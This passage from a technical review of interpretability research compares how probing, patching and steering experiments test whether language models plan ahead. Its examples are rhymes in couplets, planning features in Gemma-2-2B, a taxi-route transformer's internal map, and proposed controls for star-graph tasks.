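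Each model needs its own random baseline because the hidden states differ in width. The typical cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is about 1/√d, where d is the width. That is 0.09 at width 128 and 0.016 at width 4,096, so a random edit is more likely to disturb the plan by accident in the small model. A stricter baseline would steer between two node names that don't appear in the problem, because ordinary inputs already produce changes like that in the hidden states.

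The edits also need comparable strengths in the two models. With m = 1, the steering vector is as long as the natural difference between the two labels, so the same m gives edits of roughly comparable strength even if the models' hidden states have different scales. Researchers should still try several values of m. As with probes, they should choose the layer and strength on one set of problems and run the test on a separate set that both models solve.

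### Rhyme information at the line break

Ma and Rui tested 14 pretrained models with probes and patching and got very different results from the two methods. Their probes could decode the upcoming rhyme at the line break, and this signal grew with model size in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They then patched in hidden states from a prompt whose first line ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and measured how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table shows these percentages when they patched every layer at one position.

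| Model | Patch at the last word of line 1 | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In the ten other models, patching the line break never changed more than 7% of rhymes. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time, the effect moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30 and peaked at 63% at layer 33. They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30.

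The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% has a wide interval, from 48% to 78%. But the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much larger than that uncertainty, and steering gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family. Ma and Rui also tried replacing the last word's hidden state with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence, which almost never produced the new rhyme. Disruption alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, although these replacements aren't random edits of equal size.

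The result for Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B is a serious reason for caution about planning probes. If the line break attends to the last word of the line, it will contain information about the rhyme, whether or not the model later retrieves it from that position. A small transformer trained on star graphs could show the same pattern if its final prompt token collected information about the goal's neighbors that the model didn't use.

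Patching can also miss information that a model would use if its usual source were blocked. Maar and colleagues blocked Gemma-3-27B's attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model could still plan and rhyme well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. So the model reads the line break but doesn't need it if it can attend to the last word. Blocking attention to the last word in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B would show whether those models can use the line break as a backup.

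### Is implicit planning universal?

Maar and colleagues' measurements mostly agree with Ma and Rui's, though the two teams' conclusions sound opposed. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" in language models, starting from one billion parameters. They steered 23 open models of up to 32 billion parameters from one rhyme family to another, for example from words like "sing" to words like "light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all of them. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

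The disagreement comes from their different criteria. Ma and Rui test whether the rhyme information has moved to the line break and whether the model reads it there. Maar and colleagues accept evidence from edits at either the line break or the last word of the first line. But that word is part of the prompt, so editing its hidden state is a lot like changing the prompt. The edit would also switch the rhyme in a model that did no planning and used the first line's last word only when choosing the final word of the second. Steering the goal token in a star graph would have the same problem.

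Their better evidence comes from the words before the rhyme. In the regeneration test, they removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, even though the word to rhyme with was gone. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme family about as often. So the models must have written the second line at least partly to suit its ending. However, Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

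Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions, for instance from "elephant" to "whale". This changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" or "an" before the noun. As in the accountant example, a lookup made only when the noun is due can't explain that. The results are evidence that many models can prepare for a word that is coming soon, but not that small models generally store a plan at the line break and follow it through the line.

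### Planning and improvisation in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, count a model as planning only if one of its features meets two conditions. First, the feature must promote a specific later token. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the later token, they call it improvisation.

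Nainani and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhyme for this line. Gemma answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but its features for "habit" had no effect until the final word, so they classed this as improvisation. Gemma's circuit also contained features for sounds, such as "/et/". A model that prepared for any word with the right sound, without choosing one, could pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail this one.

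The same model gave mixed results on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. Nainani and colleagues classed 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and did not class the other 36 as either. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. A feature for "1", the index of that element, was active before the model wrote the comma leading to the sorting rule. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed.

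Another case shows that even these criteria can be too loose. The task was to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, and the supposed plan for a "2" in the formula began at the word "find" in the instructions. Judging by the prompt format, the word "tetrahedral" came later, so the model couldn't have planned the formula at that point. Suppressing a feature there evidently affected the answer, but a feature can influence a later token without being a plan for it. The procedure also doesn't include random edits of equal size for comparison, which would show how often an arbitrary disturbance removes the later token.

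*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) also has a problem with timing. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" to mean that a model commits to an answer early and never corrects it. In Gemma 2 2B, he suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added one for "around", trying each position in the prompt. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 everywhere except the last position, where it jumped to 0.457. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar spike. But the rhyme was the next word after that position, so there were no words in between for the model to prepare. In a correction from July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same edit at the line break has no effect in either model.

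Jacopin had also tried six other methods on Gemma 2 2B, including steering and patching, and none produced the target word. Patching can change rhymes in a small model, though. When Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line in the one-billion-parameter Llama-3, the rhyme changed 59% of the time. They counted any word with the new rhyme, whereas Jacopin wanted one specific word and made most of his edits just before the model wrote the rhyming word.

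He also suggests that a model may need more than 16 layers to maintain a decision, because Gemma, with 26 layers, rhymes more reliably than Llama, with 16. If so, an eight-layer control might represent several answers without selecting one in advance. But the hypothesis is based on two models that also differ in training data and design.

| Study | Where the edit goes | What has to change | Result |
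|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | The line break | The rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B passes |
| Maar and colleagues | The last word or the line break; the end of a question | The rhyme or answer, and words before it | All 23 models pass |
| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier position with a feature for the later token | The next token, one in between, and the later token | Mixed in Gemma-2-2B |
| Jacopin | Each position in turn | The next word | Works only at the last position |

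For a star graph, the most useful criterion combines the strictest parts of these criteria. The edit should change the model's representation of a later node, not of the goal, and the model's first step should switch to the branch that contains the new node.

### The map inside a taxi model

Training a model from scratch on generated data doesn't guarantee that researchers know how it works. Othello-GPT passes causal tests, since editing its internal representation of the board changes its moves, but researchers have misjudged other models they trained. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, giving each model a start, a destination and a list of turns. The model trained on random routes made legal turns 99% of the time, but when they reconstructed a map from its routes, the map included many streets that don't exist. The model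 also did badly when they repeatedly forced it off course. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the real street map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the same model's hidden states. The model was trained from scratch but is not small. With 48 layers of width 1,600, it is as large as the biggest GPT-2. For 99.6% of intersections, they could decode the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they placed the taxi one move from its goal and edited the hidden state to represent a different intersection, also one move from the goal but in another direction. The model then chose the right move for the false location in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without an edit, and it did so 8% of the time when they used random intersections instead.

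Linear probes decoded location with 98% accuracy, but edits along the probes' directions worked at most 59% of the time. Edits based on differences between average hidden states worked 93% of the time. A direction that is good for reading a label may be poor for changing it, so a failed edit along a probe's direction is weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

A model with an accurate map can still drive down streets that don't exist. Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these errors to interference. The model represents 4,516 intersections as directions in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of the variation lies in 244 of those dimensions, so many directions overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, the signal for another intersection can be stronger, and the model makes a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly when the taxi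 had already made many moves and was still far from its goal, a situation that was very rare in training. Strengthening the signal for the correct location after each move raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

A researcher who relied on the reconstructed map might have chosen this model as a negative control for location probes. The probes would have succeeded, and the researcher would have wrongly concluded that the probes were faulty.

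The model isn't a good positive control for planning either. It chooses turns using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pair of directions in the hidden state that encode which way the destination lies. When they ablated the compass, the share of long trips that reached the goal fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of moves remained legal. Ablating two random directions had no effect. With a map and a compass, the model can choose each turn without working out the route, much as a model can on an open grid. A probe for the turn after next might still do well, because the taxi's location and the direction of its goal make some turns more likely than others.

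The study also compared models with the same number of layers and similar probe scores. A version of width 384 scored 99.7%, and the wide one scored 99.6%. But location was easiest to decode at layer 40 in the width-384 model, instead of layer 18, and that model confused locations only a third as often. Training data made a much bigger difference. When the wide architecture was trained on near-shortest routes, the score fell to 17.1%. A mechanism found in one control may therefore not hold even for another control trained on different data.

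### From a small model to a pretrained one

A mechanism found in a small model is a reasonable hypothesis about a pretrained one if it explains the small model's answers on nearly all new problems and appears in runs with different seeds. The pretrained model must also solve the same problems without writing out its reasoning. The evidence should include edits that change the small model's answers as predicted. For example, the attention pattern Xu and colleagues measured on star graphs suggests that their network traces back from the goal, but they would need to edit the intermediate nodes to confirm it.

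The hypothesis should describe what the model computes and in what order, not which layers or heads do it, because even related models can distribute the computation differently. Maar and colleagues found that two heads in layers 30 and 31 of Gemma2 9B carry most of the rhyme information to later words in the cases they examined. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found five heads that carry it from the last word to the line break. Researchers should also calculate new steering vectors for each model, since a direction from a network of width 128 has no meaning in one of width 4,096.

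Suppose a small model solves star graphs with five-node branches by working backward from the goal to the start, one node at a time. If a pretrained model does the same, nodes near the goal should become decodable in earlier layers than nodes near the start. Steering the representation of the third node should switch the first step to another branch, and ablating it should lower accuracy toward chance, while random edits of the same size should have neither effect.

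If steering the third node fails at every layer and position where it is decodable, but steering the goal works, the pretrained model probably doesn't use that node to choose its first step. The case against the shared mechanism would be stronger if the model also kept its accuracy after researchers ablated the node in all those places at once. Ablating it in only one place wouldn't be enough, because the model might have a second copy elsewhere, as Gemma-3-27B does with its rhymes.
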